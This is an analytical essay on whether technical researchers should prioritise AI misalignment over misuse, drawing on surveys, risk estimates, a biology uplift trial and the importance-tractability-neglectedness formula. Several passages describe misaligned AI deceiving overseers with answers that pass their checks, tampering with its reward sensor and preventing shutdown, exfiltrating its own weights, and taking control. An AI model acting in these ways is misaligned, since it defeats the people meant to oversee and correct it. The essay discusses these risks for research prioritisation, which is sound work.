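# Neglectedness and comparative advantage as reasons to work on AI misalignment rather than AI misuse

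## Two claims about misalignment and misuse

Misalignment and misuse are two ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals that neither its developers nor its users intended. Misuse means a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause serious harm, and the system does what they ask. Some people who study these risks think technical researchers, mostly trained in machine learning, should work on misalignment and leave misuse to others.

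Two separate claims support that advice. The size claim is that misalignment is the largest source of catastrophic risk from AI. The allocation claim is that technical researchers should work on misalignment because others are already in a position to handle misuse. Police forces, treaties and security services deal with people who do harm, while almost nobody deals with machines that have goals of their own. People often make the two claims together, but they need different evidence. The size claim depends on how AI systems will behave and how much damage malicious people could do with them. The allocation claim depends on who works on each problem, how well they do it, and what a researcher would achieve by working on either one.

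### What the terms cover

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, gives an example of each problem. A hacker who gets an AI system's help to attack critical infrastructure is misusing it. A system is misaligned if it gives its human overseers confident answers that it knows are wrong but that survive their checks. The two cases differ in whether the system does what a malicious user wants or works against overseers who mean well.

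Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because the defences differ. To stop the hacker, a developer can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious requests, restrict access to vetted users and guard the model against theft. These measures don't give a misaligned system better goals. To do that, the developer has to improve the training itself and, as a second line of defence, treat the system the way a company treats an employee it does not trust. Some cases involve both misuse and misalignment. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle its own parameters out of the company.

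DeepMind's definition of misuse is narrower than the one above in one respect, because it covers only harm that goes against the developer's intent. It excludes harm by a government that builds an AI system and uses it against its own population. Leaving out that case would make the allocation claim look stronger than it is, because such a government may also command the police who are supposed to prevent misuse.

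Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misuse also requires a fair degree of alignment. The more reliably a system does what its operator wants, the more useful it is to someone with terrible aims. A would-be dictator, for example, cannot carry out a plan with a system that ignores orders.

Both claims concern only catastrophes. Shah and colleagues consider incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity, which excludes ordinary fraud or a ransomware attack on one hospital. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe an extreme case of misalignment and one of misuse, both involving AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. In a takeover catastrophe, a misaligned system disempowers humanity, and people either go extinct or permanently lose control of their future. In a misuse catastrophe, a few people use an aligned system to subjugate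 everyone else.

Comparing disasters short of these extremes requires a common measure. In an interview with Filan (2021), Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, suggested using the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If alignment failed completely, Christiano expected the loss to be close to total.

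### Misalignment, misuse and incompetence

Discussions of AI risk often add a third category, incompetence, and credit the three-way division to Christiano. In this scheme, a misaligned system does not try to do what people want. A misused system does what someone hostile or foolish wants. An incompetent system tries to do what people want but fails because it is unreliable or understands people poorly. Shah and colleagues call a similar category "mistakes". Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by overloading it.

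The wording of the three categories comes from *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability* (Peter4444, 2022), a forum post that cites a talk by Christiano. Christiano gave the talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), at an effective altruism conference. It distinguishes what a system is trying to do from how well it does it, which separates misalignment from ordinary malfunction. A reader's summary under *ai alignment landscape*, Christiano's own post about the talk, lists the top-level headings as alignment, competence, and coping with the impacts of AI. The last of these is broader than preventing misuse.

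Incompetence plays little part in the argument over where researchers should work. Peter4444 gave three tentative reasons to worry about it less: people will not use an obviously incompetent system, companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their systems more competent, and experts such as Christiano are less worried about it. Christiano is less worried because he hopes AI can avoid catastrophe without a deep understanding of people. Like the allocation claim, the point about commercial motives is a reason for researchers to leave a problem to those who already have the money and motive to solve it. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because they think testing and other standard engineering practices should work about as well on AI mistakes as they have on human ones.

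Some risks also fall outside the three categories. Shah and colleagues treat structural risks separately. These are harms that arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault. Christiano, who thinks mostly about alignment, told Filan he fears that AI will change how people talk and think about what they want, and that humanity will settle on bad values with nobody outside to notice the error. To be the largest source of catastrophic risk, misalignment has to outweigh all of these as well as misuse. The allocation claim is easier to support on this point because it compares only misalignment and misuse.

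### The allocation claim step by step

Written out as an argument, the allocation claim has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Security institutions already work on misuse. (These are police, courts, intelligence services, cyber agencies, and the treaties and bodies that limit the spread of weapons.)
2. They do it well enough, or will adapt in time.
3. Misalignment has no comparable body of workers.
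4. Technical researchers add more to misalignment than to misuse.
5. So technical researchers should work on misalignment.

Premises 1 and 3 concern neglectedness, which is how few people and how little money already go to a problem. A head count could in principle settle them, but some work is hard to classify. For example, detectives pursued criminal hackers before the hackers had AI, and someone would have to decide how much of their work now counts as work on AI misuse.

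Premise 2 is needed because a problem can have many people working on it and still be poorly handled. If police and treaty bodies could not cope with AI-assisted attacks, their numbers would not be a reason for others to avoid working on the problem. The premise also includes a prediction that institutions will adapt in time, so their past success supports it only to the extent that AI resembles what they faced before.

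Premise 4 concerns comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other valuable work by doing it than anyone else would, even if they are not the best at it. A machine learning researcher might be better than a police analyst at tracing AI-assisted fraud but still do more good by working on misalignment, if the analyst can do most of the fraud work and none of the alignment work. Premise 4 does not follow from the premises about neglectedness, because a given researcher may be unable to make progress on a problem even when very few people work on it.

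An online exchange about AI risk contains a short version of premises 1 and 2. One commenter worried that someone would tell a powerful AI system to make money and avoid getting caught doing anything illegal. Another replied that this was more of a social problem than an alignment problem. In this second commenter's view, society should ensure that powerful AI systems mostly belong to companies with legal liability, rather than being open for anyone to take, and that law enforcement gets them before criminals do. The second commenter also doubted that making AI better at pursuing its intended goals would help against misuse at all. The reply is a reasonable sketch of how institutions could cope, but it supports premise 2 only if someone puts these measures in place.

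Neither the size claim nor the allocation claim entails the other. Suppose misalignment is the larger risk, but police cannot stop a certain kind of attack and only machine learning engineers can build a safeguard against it. Then some technical researchers should work on misuse, even though the size claim is true. Now suppose misuse is twice as dangerous as misalignment, and one more researcher could remove either a millionth of the misuse risk or a hundred-thousandth of the misalignment risk. That researcher would remove five times as much danger by working on misalignment, so the advice to work on misalignment is still right even though the size claim is false.

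The same numbers expose a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion. If "add more" means faster progress on the problem, the conclusion follows only when misalignment is large enough for the progress to be worth having. Had misuse been a thousand times as dangerous, the researcher in the example should have worked on misuse. The allocation claim can do without the claim that misalignment is the largest risk, but it cannot do without any view of size. (Scale, neglectedness and the ease of making progress can all go into one formula.)

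### An early form of the division

The idea that technical researchers should work on misalignment and leave misuse to others is at least ten years old. It developed at Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, when hardly anyone worked on either problem. The funder's short 2015 investigation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found a few small institutes in the field. The best known were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each with about $1 million a year.

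Within that small field, misuse was studied less than misalignment. The institutes had concentrated on the risk of losing control of advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy found less analysis of AI as a weapon or a means of social control, although these risks seemed potentially as important. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought that AI's effect on military strategy and nuclear deterrence might be among the most serious and understudied risks, and among the hardest to address. Open Philanthropy left the question of which risk was larger for later. Its finding and premise 1 could both be right about how neglected misuse was, because Open Philanthropy counted people who studied AI risk, while premise 1 counts police and security services.

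A year later, in May 2016, the funder made AI risk a major priority. Holden Karnofsky explained why in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post with the same main title, and divided the gravest dangers into "misuse risks" and "accident risks". Misuse risks came from AI speeding up the development of enormously powerful technologies, which authoritarians or terrorists could then obtain. Accident risks came from systems that pursue their given goals in unexpected and harmful ways. This second category is somewhat wider than misalignment, since it includes systems that fail to notice that their circumstances have changed, which is closer to incompetence.

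Karnofsky's example of an accident shows why the problem seemed to call for technical work. Developers can train a system to maximise a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. A more capable system, acting in the real world, might find that it can get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and then preventing anyone from switching the system off or undoing the change. This would maximise the reward the developers specified without doing what they wanted. A system might also pass every test and discover this strategy only after release, when it had enough access to the world to carry it out. Karnofsky wanted machine learning researchers to design systems that would not behave like this.

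For misuse, Karnofsky instead wanted institutions with strong policy expertise that would think through how governments, companies and individual researchers should react as AI became more powerful. These institutions could start on nearer problems, such as the misuse of surveillance and drones. Machine learning researchers could help the policy experts spot signs that a given scenario was becoming more likely. Open Philanthropy's grant programme likewise offered to support both technical research on accidents and strategic and policy work on society's preparedness.

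This resembles premise 4 because it assigns technical skill to the accident problem, but premises 1 and 2 are missing. Karnofsky called the whole cause highly neglected, including misuse, and ranked only the "other risks", such as job losses from automation, as somewhat less neglected. He hoped to see more of the policy institutions and did not rely on existing security services to handle misuse.

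The division did not rest on the size claim either. Karnofsky thought the potential damage from misuse was "nearly limitless", and had the rough impression that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, given that people would take precautions. Researchers disagreed widely about this, which Karnofsky saw as a reason for technical work on accidents. Attention could move to misuse if the work showed that accidents were easy to prevent, and the work would be all the more valuable if it showed that they were hard to prevent. Karnofsky also worried that people paid to study misuse would have an incentive to seek attention and might bring on premature regulation.

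### A comparison nobody had made

Six years after Karnofsky's post, there was still little research to help people choose between the two problems. In May 2022 Peter4444 asked other forum users for work that compared the risks from misalignment, misuse and incompetence, and how far research could reduce each of them. Peter4444 had found detailed studies of particular dangers, but none that compared misalignment with misuse, and a survey of experts that left war out of its misuse category and did not include the experts' reasons for their views. There were opinions on how hard alignment would be, but nothing similar on misuse.

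The one substantive reply came from Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper that the examples of the hacker and the deceptive system come from. He thought such work "mostly hasn't been done" and pointed to a single survey, which Peter4444 had already found and which showed large disagreement.

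## Whether misalignment is the larger risk

The "largest" risk can mean the most probable, the most harmful if it happens, or the least recoverable. The invented figures below show how the ranking can change with the meaning. The first two catastrophes are cases of misuse, and in the third a misaligned AI system tries to take control.

| Catastrophe | Probability this century | Deaths in the first year | Chance that humanity never recovers, if it happens |
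|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to shut down power grids | 20% | 1 million | 0% |
| Terrorists use AI to engineer a pandemic | 3% | 500 million | 2% |
| A misaligned system tries to take control | 2% | 5 million | 50% |

The attack on power grids is the most probable, the pandemic kills the most people, and the misaligned system's attempt to take control is the hardest to recover from. The ranking also depends on which columns are combined. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 15 million expected deaths from the pandemic and 100,000 from the misaligned system. Multiplying probability by the chance of no recovery gives 0.06% for the pandemic and 1% for the misaligned system. With these figures, someone who mainly wants to save lives in the near future should worry most about the pandemic, and someone who mainly cares about humanity's long-term future should worry most about the misaligned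 system.

Christiano's measure, the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, takes account of all three meanings. In practice it gives most weight to whether humanity recovers, because a disaster that humanity gets over takes away only a small part of a very long future. The size claim is most plausible on a measure like this, but a person can reasonably reject the measure and would then need different evidence.

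### Estimates of permanent catastrophe

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) compared misalignment and misuse as causes of permanent catastrophe in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which is now five years old. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked each researcher to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or a future that falls permanently and drastically short of what was possible. The researchers then divided 100% probability among five scenarios and a sixth option for anything else.

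Three of the five scenarios involved misalignment. In the first, one or a few superintelligent systems have goals that nobody has tested and, as the blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* puts it, "wield far-future technology". In the second, training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and people lose all control once those systems are capable enough. In the third, which is more gradual, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The other two were a human war that AI had made worse and deliberate misuse.

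The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for the "other" option it was 20%. When Clarke and colleagues added up each person's answers for the three misalignment scenarios, the median total was 50%. This is much more than the sum of the three medians, because individual researchers tended to favour one scenario strongly and disagreed about which. By these medians, misalignment accounted for about half of the probability and deliberate misuse for at most 12.5%.

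These answers favour the size claim, but the researchers' median confidence in them was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. They had also chosen to work on AI risk when most discussion in the field was about misaligned systems taking control. People who thought misuse was the greater danger may have gone into biosecurity or arms control instead, and Clarke and colleagues would not have written to them.

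Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, had reached a similar ranking a year earlier. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and another 1 in 30 from human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites this last figure as a hint of what AI might help people to invent. Even if every engineered pandemic and every unforeseen danger counted as AI misuse, the two would add up to 1 in 15, still less than 1 in 10. But Ord offered the figures as rough orders of magnitude and thought each could easily be three times too high or too low. An error of that size in either the unaligned AI figure or the engineered pandemics figure could make the two equal.

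Surveys of the wider AI field are larger but separate the two risks less well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because an outcome can't be more likely to happen from one cause than from any cause. The same pattern had appeared in 2022. Naming the cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine, and the effect is as large as many of the differences that a comparison of misalignment with misuse would have to detect.

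Some participants disliked the questions for a related reason. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he regretted taking part because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Katja Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. A survey can establish that without naming a mechanism, but then it can't support the claim that misalignment is the larger risk, because that claim depends on the mechanism.

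Forecasters with good track records, known as superforecasters, give much lower figures. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a tournament in which they gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts in the same tournament gave 3%. If well-informed groups disagree this much about the total risk, their views on how much of it comes from misalignment rather than misuse deserve only modest weight.

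### Estimates of smaller and nearer catastrophes

When researchers ask about harm short of extinction, misuse tends to rank above misalignment. Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of their participants how much concern each of eleven troubling scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and the same share did so for authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations.

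Two of the scenarios described misalignment. In one, a powerful system whose goals are "not set right" causes a catastrophe, and in the other, AI systems with the wrong goals gain great power and leave people with less say over decisions. Neither was among the five scenarios that worried the most people. The fifth worried 71%, so each of these two must have worried 71% or less. In the journal version's chart, which orders the scenarios by extreme concern, dangerous groups come fifth, the catastrophe from badly set goals seventh, and the loss of human decision-making tenth. As Grace and colleagues point out, people might be concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and we can't tell which from their answers. Deepfakes and other false information worried the most people, at 86%, presumably because people saw them as nearly certain and not because they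 expected millions of deaths.

Another part of the survey summarised a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very advanced system will do exactly what people request, which may not be what they want. More than half of those who answered called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems. Many AI researchers therefore seem to regard misalignment as a serious problem without concluding, as people who consider it the larger risk often do, that it should take priority.

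In a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 AI risks. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk in their own area of knowledge, experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030.

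If organisations and governments take no new precautions, the experts expect a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% from misalignment. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the figures fall to 12% and 9%. Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts, whatever their speciality, which three risks worried them most, and weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice.

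The gap between the two risks is small. The uncertainty range for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, includes the estimate for misalignment. A separate category, "dangerous capabilities", is at 21.5%. It covers harm from systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the cause is a malicious user, a misaligned system or a malfunction. The order could be reversed, depending on how much of that category belongs to misalignment. The experts also gave 18% to the concentration of power and resources in the hands of those who control AI, slightly more than to misalignment.

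The study also sets a low bar for catastrophe, counting any outcome with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. This helps explain why the experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions, which is higher than their figure for misalignment. A tournament that Saeri and colleagues mention for comparison set the bar at 800 million deaths, and its forecasters gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. Some of the difference arises because specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters do. Still, the study counts a very expensive cyberattack and human extinction as the same outcome, so its estimates cannot be used to tell which risk is least recoverable.

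The choice of 2030 also matters. A system has to be extremely capable to take control from humanity, while a criminal group can do great damage with a much weaker one. A five-year forecast therefore probably leaves out more of the danger from misalignment than of the danger from misuse. (This is partly the argument that misuse arrives first, which concerns urgency more than size.)

### How much AI helps attackers

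Opinion surveys are weak evidence for either risk, but researchers can test some misuse risks by experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international panel, lists biological weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. These categories don't rank the risks. For biological weapons, it is more useful to ask how many additional people could make one with AI's help.

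AI systems do very well on written tests of the relevant knowledge. 80,000 Hours points to the Virology Capabilities Test, on which several leading models scored higher than human virologists. But laboratory work also takes manual skill and practical judgement, and these tests don't measure whether a beginner can turn good advice into a working experiment.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether LLMs help novices with laboratory biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. All of them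 could use the ordinary internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI users did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), although chance could explain the difference. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

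The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help, because only nine people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues therefore combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At the top of that range, AI would more than double the number of beginners who succeed at a typical task.

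The result may also already be out of date, because models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025 and people have become better at using them. The trial did not include trained biologists, who may gain more from AI because they can recognise a wrong answer and already have the manual skills. It did not include governments either. 80,000 Hours thinks that large companies and powerful states are more likely than terrorists to control AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction, although terrorists might get around a model's safeguards, steal a model or use an open-weight one.

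Cyberattacks are a common form of misuse but are less likely to cause a permanent catastrophe. According to 80,000 Hours, even the most damaging attacks on whole societies would come nowhere near causing extinction. The exception would be an attack that gives someone access to another weapon, for example by triggering a nuclear launch or exposing the information needed to make a pathogen. Some of the most likely kinds of misuse are therefore also among the easiest to recover from, which is one reason misuse can be more probable than misalignment but less likely to do permanent damage.

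### Whether losing control would be more final

The main argument that misalignment is the larger risk is that a serious enough alignment failure would remove humanity's ability to correct it. Whatever a system's goal is, the system will usually achieve less of it if people switch it off or change the goal. A capable misaligned system therefore has a reason to prevent both, as the reward-tampering system in Karnofsky's example does. If such a system surpasses people at planning, persuasion and technology, they may never be able to correct it.

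A successful AI takeover would normally be permanent, whereas a pandemic would have to be extraordinarily lethal for humanity never to recover. A virus cannot plan or seek out survivors, who can isolate themselves, develop vaccines and rebuild. Even a disease that killed nine people in ten would leave hundreds of millions alive. Most terrorists also have goals that require survivors, such as a change of government or a place in history.

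If this is right, misalignment could be the larger risk even though the experts in the Delphi study gave misuse a higher probability of catastrophe (21%) than misalignment (about 17%). If a misalignment catastrophe were just a quarter more likely than a misuse catastrophe to be permanent, misalignment would be the slightly larger source of permanent catastrophe. This calculation is crude, since most of the catastrophes the experts had in mind were probably far smaller than a takeover.

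One weakness of the argument is that it applies only to misaligned systems that are able to win. A company can switch off a weaker system, find out what went wrong and train it again. The gradual scenario in the survey by Clarke and colleagues is a partial exception, because people might lose influence so slowly that nobody decides to intervene. But the argument gives no reason to think that most alignment failures will be irreversible, and the claim that misalignment is the larger risk depends on how many would be.

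Defenders of work on misuse also reply that some misuse could be as irreversible as misalignment. Natural pandemics have been among the deadliest events in history, and 80,000 Hours warns that engineered ones could spread more easily and kill a larger share of those infected. An attacker could also release several pathogens at once. Weapons that nobody has imagined are harder to assess, but physicists first described the theory of nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. If AI compresses decades of research into a few years, the next such weapon could arrive with less warning. These possibilities weaken the contrast between misuse and misalignment but don't remove it, because killing everyone is much harder than killing most people and few attackers have reason to try.

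Permanent tyranny is a stronger counterexample. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a misuse catastrophe in which a small group uses aligned AI to subjugate everyone else. Past dictatorships depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and often collapsed when the dictator died. A group with sufficiently capable AI might need far fewer people to cooperate, and its systems could keep enforcing its wishes for generations. An AI takeover is hard to reverse because of the system's capability, and a tyrant with an equally capable, obedient system would have the same advantage.

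The two risks may still differ in how much would be lost. Human tyrants have human values, even if terrible ones, and would probably want some people to live well. A misaligned system might have no use for people. But a regime that deliberately inflicts suffering could be worse than extinction. Which outcome is worse depends on values as well as predictions, so no survey of AI researchers can settle it.

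### How well the evidence supports the size claim

The claim that misalignment is the largest risk has little support if "largest" means most probable. In the best recent survey, misuse and the concentration of power both rank as slightly more probable than misalignment for the years to 2030. If "largest" means most harmful when it happens, neither misalignment nor misuse is clearly larger, because the worst cases of both end in extinction or something close to it.

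The claim is easier to defend if it means that misalignment is the most likely cause of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Ord's estimates and the survey by Clarke and colleagues both support it, and there is a plausible explanation of why losing control of AI would be hard to undo. But both sets of estimates date from 2021 or earlier and rest on little data. The explanation also gives much stronger grounds for ranking misalignment above terrorism than for ranking it above a seizure of power by people who control AI. Someone who considers such a seizure likely, and counts it as misuse, has good reason to doubt that misalignment is the larger risk even in this sense.

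These sources therefore support a fairly modest claim about size, that misalignment is probably a larger source of permanent catastrophe than misuse by terrorists and criminals, perhaps by a factor of three or four. A difference of that size is not enough by itself to decide where a researcher should work, because the number of people working on each problem can easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

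## How scale, neglectedness and tractability combine

Suppose misalignment is about three times as large a problem as misuse, and a tenth as many people work on it. To find where one more person would do the most good, a researcher has to combine these two estimates with a third, how much progress people make when they try. The usual tool is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, in which importance means scale. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *ITN framework*, Karnofsky developed it around 2013 to help a funder choose between causes. In late 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave it a mathematical form, which 80,000 Hours adopted.

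### The formula

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that one extra person would do into three ratios:

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in people
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in people ÷ extra person

Multiplying scale, neglectedness and tractability gives the good done per extra person. The other terms, "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in people", cancel because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The same formula works for money, with dollars in place of people.

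Neglectedness is one divided by the number of people already working in a field, because one extra person is a 1% increase in a field of 100 people but only a 0.01% increase in a field of 10,000. Tractability is how much progress a given percentage increase produces. 80,000 Hours measures it by the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve, which might be 10% for a fairly tractable problem and 0.1% for a much less tractable one.

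The formula is easiest to use when returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of the workforce achieves the same amount. Going from 1,000 people to 2,000 then helps only as much as going from 100 to 200, although it takes ten times as many recruits. Let S be the scale of the problem, R the number of people already working on it, and k a constant that measures tractability. Apart from a fixed starting amount, the total benefit of their work is

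S · k · ln R

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of ln R is 1/R, so one more person adds about

S · k / R

This is the product of scale, tractability and neglectedness. The approximation is good even for small fields. With 100 people at work, the exact gain from one more is 0.00995 times S·k, and the formula gives 0.01. (The constant k differs slightly from 80,000 Hours' measure, because a doubling solves 0.69k of the problem. The 0.69 is the same for every problem and drops out of comparisons.)

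### Why returns might be logarithmic

The usual reason to expect diminishing returns is that people do the easiest work first. In the talk *Prospecting for Gold* (2016), Cotton-Barratt compares this to a gold field where the first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground, the next need shovels, and later ones need heavy machinery. The first book on superintelligence likewise mattered more than the 101st would.

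This reasoning doesn't fit a problem where nobody benefits until someone finds the whole solution. Alignment could be such a problem, if a superintelligent system with slightly wrong goals is as dangerous as one with very wrong goals. Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) models this case as a threshold of total work, below which nothing is achieved and at which the problem is solved. If researchers don't know the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten, they can reasonably spread their probability evenly over the orders of magnitude. For example, if they think the solution will take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, that range contains about ten doublings, so each doubling has about a one in ten chance of reaching the threshold. Expected progress therefore still grows logarithmically with total work, even though actual progress will come all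 at once.

Logarithmic returns are a starting assumption for people who know little else about a problem, and people often know more. A reader commenting on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (Kwa, 2022) made this point with the example of a COVID-19 vaccine. When the disease appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it, but a second million dollars would have achieved almost nothing, because making and distributing a vaccine for billions of people costs far more than that.

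Kwa argues in a post that most problems worth considering should be within a factor of 100 of one another in tractability. Kwa starts with a problem that one doubling of effort has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks that with a thousand times the effort, people would have a better chance than that at almost anything possible in principle, including starting a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the first would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and important, neglected problems that easy are rare.

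Cotton-Barratt reached a similar conclusion in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). His model defines tractability as p / ln(y/z), where z is the work done so far and p is the probability that someone solves the problem by the time total work reaches y. If there is an even chance of success by the time people have done 100 times as much work as today, tractability is about 0.11. If an even chance requires 10,000 times as much work, tractability is about 0.05. A researcher who misjudges the difficulty of alignment by a factor of 100 can therefore misjudge the value of working on it by only a factor of two.

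Problems that nobody knows how to attack are an exception. Kwa's example is teleportation, where even a thousand extra physicists would not know where to start. A commenter mentioned a report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw no promising way to attack the core problem of AI risk. If that were true of all alignment research, the small number of people working on it would be a poor reason to join them.

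### A worked example

The figures below are invented and assume that misalignment, misuse and developer-side safeguards are equally tractable, so k is the same for all three and can be left out. Developer-side safeguards are protections against misuse that only the company running a model can add, and they are a small part of the misuse problem.

| Problem | Scale (S) | People at work (R) | Good done by one more person (S/R) |
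|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Misuse of every kind | 3 | 10,000 | 0.0003 |
| Developer-side safeguards | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

One more person does about 33 times as much good on misalignment as on misuse. The difference in scale accounts for a factor of 3.3, and the smaller number of people working on misalignment accounts for the other factor of ten. If the scales were swapped, with 3 for misalignment and 10 for misuse, one more person would still do three times as much good on misalignment.

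A factor of 33 is not decisive, because each input is a guess. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where every two points represent a factor of ten, so a factor of 33 is about three points. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the scores differ by four points or more, and regards a difference of three or less as closer to a toss-up.

The last row shows a bigger difficulty. When misalignment is compared with developer-side safeguards instead of with misuse as a whole, the result is an exact tie. The facts about the world are the same in both comparisons, and only the definition of the second problem changes.

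The two results are consistent because the figure for misuse as a whole is an average. Of the 10,000 people who work on misuse, 100 work on safeguards and 9,900 work on everything else, which has a scale of 2. If a new recruit joined one of these groups at random, with probability proportional to its size, the expected benefit would be 0.0003. But a machine learning researcher could choose to work on safeguards, where the benefit is 0.01.

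80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, as malaria looks better than global health in general. Dividing misuse into parts but not misalignment would therefore be unfair. Suppose 50 people work on one part of misalignment with a scale of 2. One more person there does 0.04 units of good, four times as much as one more person would do on safeguards. A researcher should compare the best opportunity in misalignment with the best one in misuse, and the total number of people in either field is a poor guide to its best opportunity.

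Linda Linsefors's post *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023) illustrates the same difficulty with climate change. Many people work on it, but only a few organisations pay to protect rainforests, which seems to be among the most effective responses. Looking for neglected solutions instead of neglected problems also has drawbacks, because there are far more solutions to list and nobody has thought of some of them yet.

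With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, the best division of people is in proportion to scale. In the example, if 10,000 people stay on misuse as a whole, misalignment remains the better choice until about 33,000 people work on it. Misalignment and safeguards are already in the right proportion, ten to one, and keeping that ratio would mean one in every eleven new recruits working on safeguards.

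A low marginal value for work on preventing misuse doesn't mean that society spends too much on it. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes how much the world should put into a problem in total from how much one more person would achieve. A government could be right to employ 10,000 people to prevent misuse even if a new graduate would be right to work on something else.

### Counting the people already at work

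80,000 Hours adds that neglect is a good sign only if others are neglecting the problem for bad reasons, such as not caring about those who would benefit. A permanent catastrophe would mostly harm future generations, who cannot vote or pay anyone to protect them, so people today may do too little to prevent one. But there can also be good reasons to stay away from misalignment. Researchers might have tried and found no way to make progress, or AI companies might have to solve the problem anyway before customers will trust their products. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other people who want to do good are likely to solve a problem without help.

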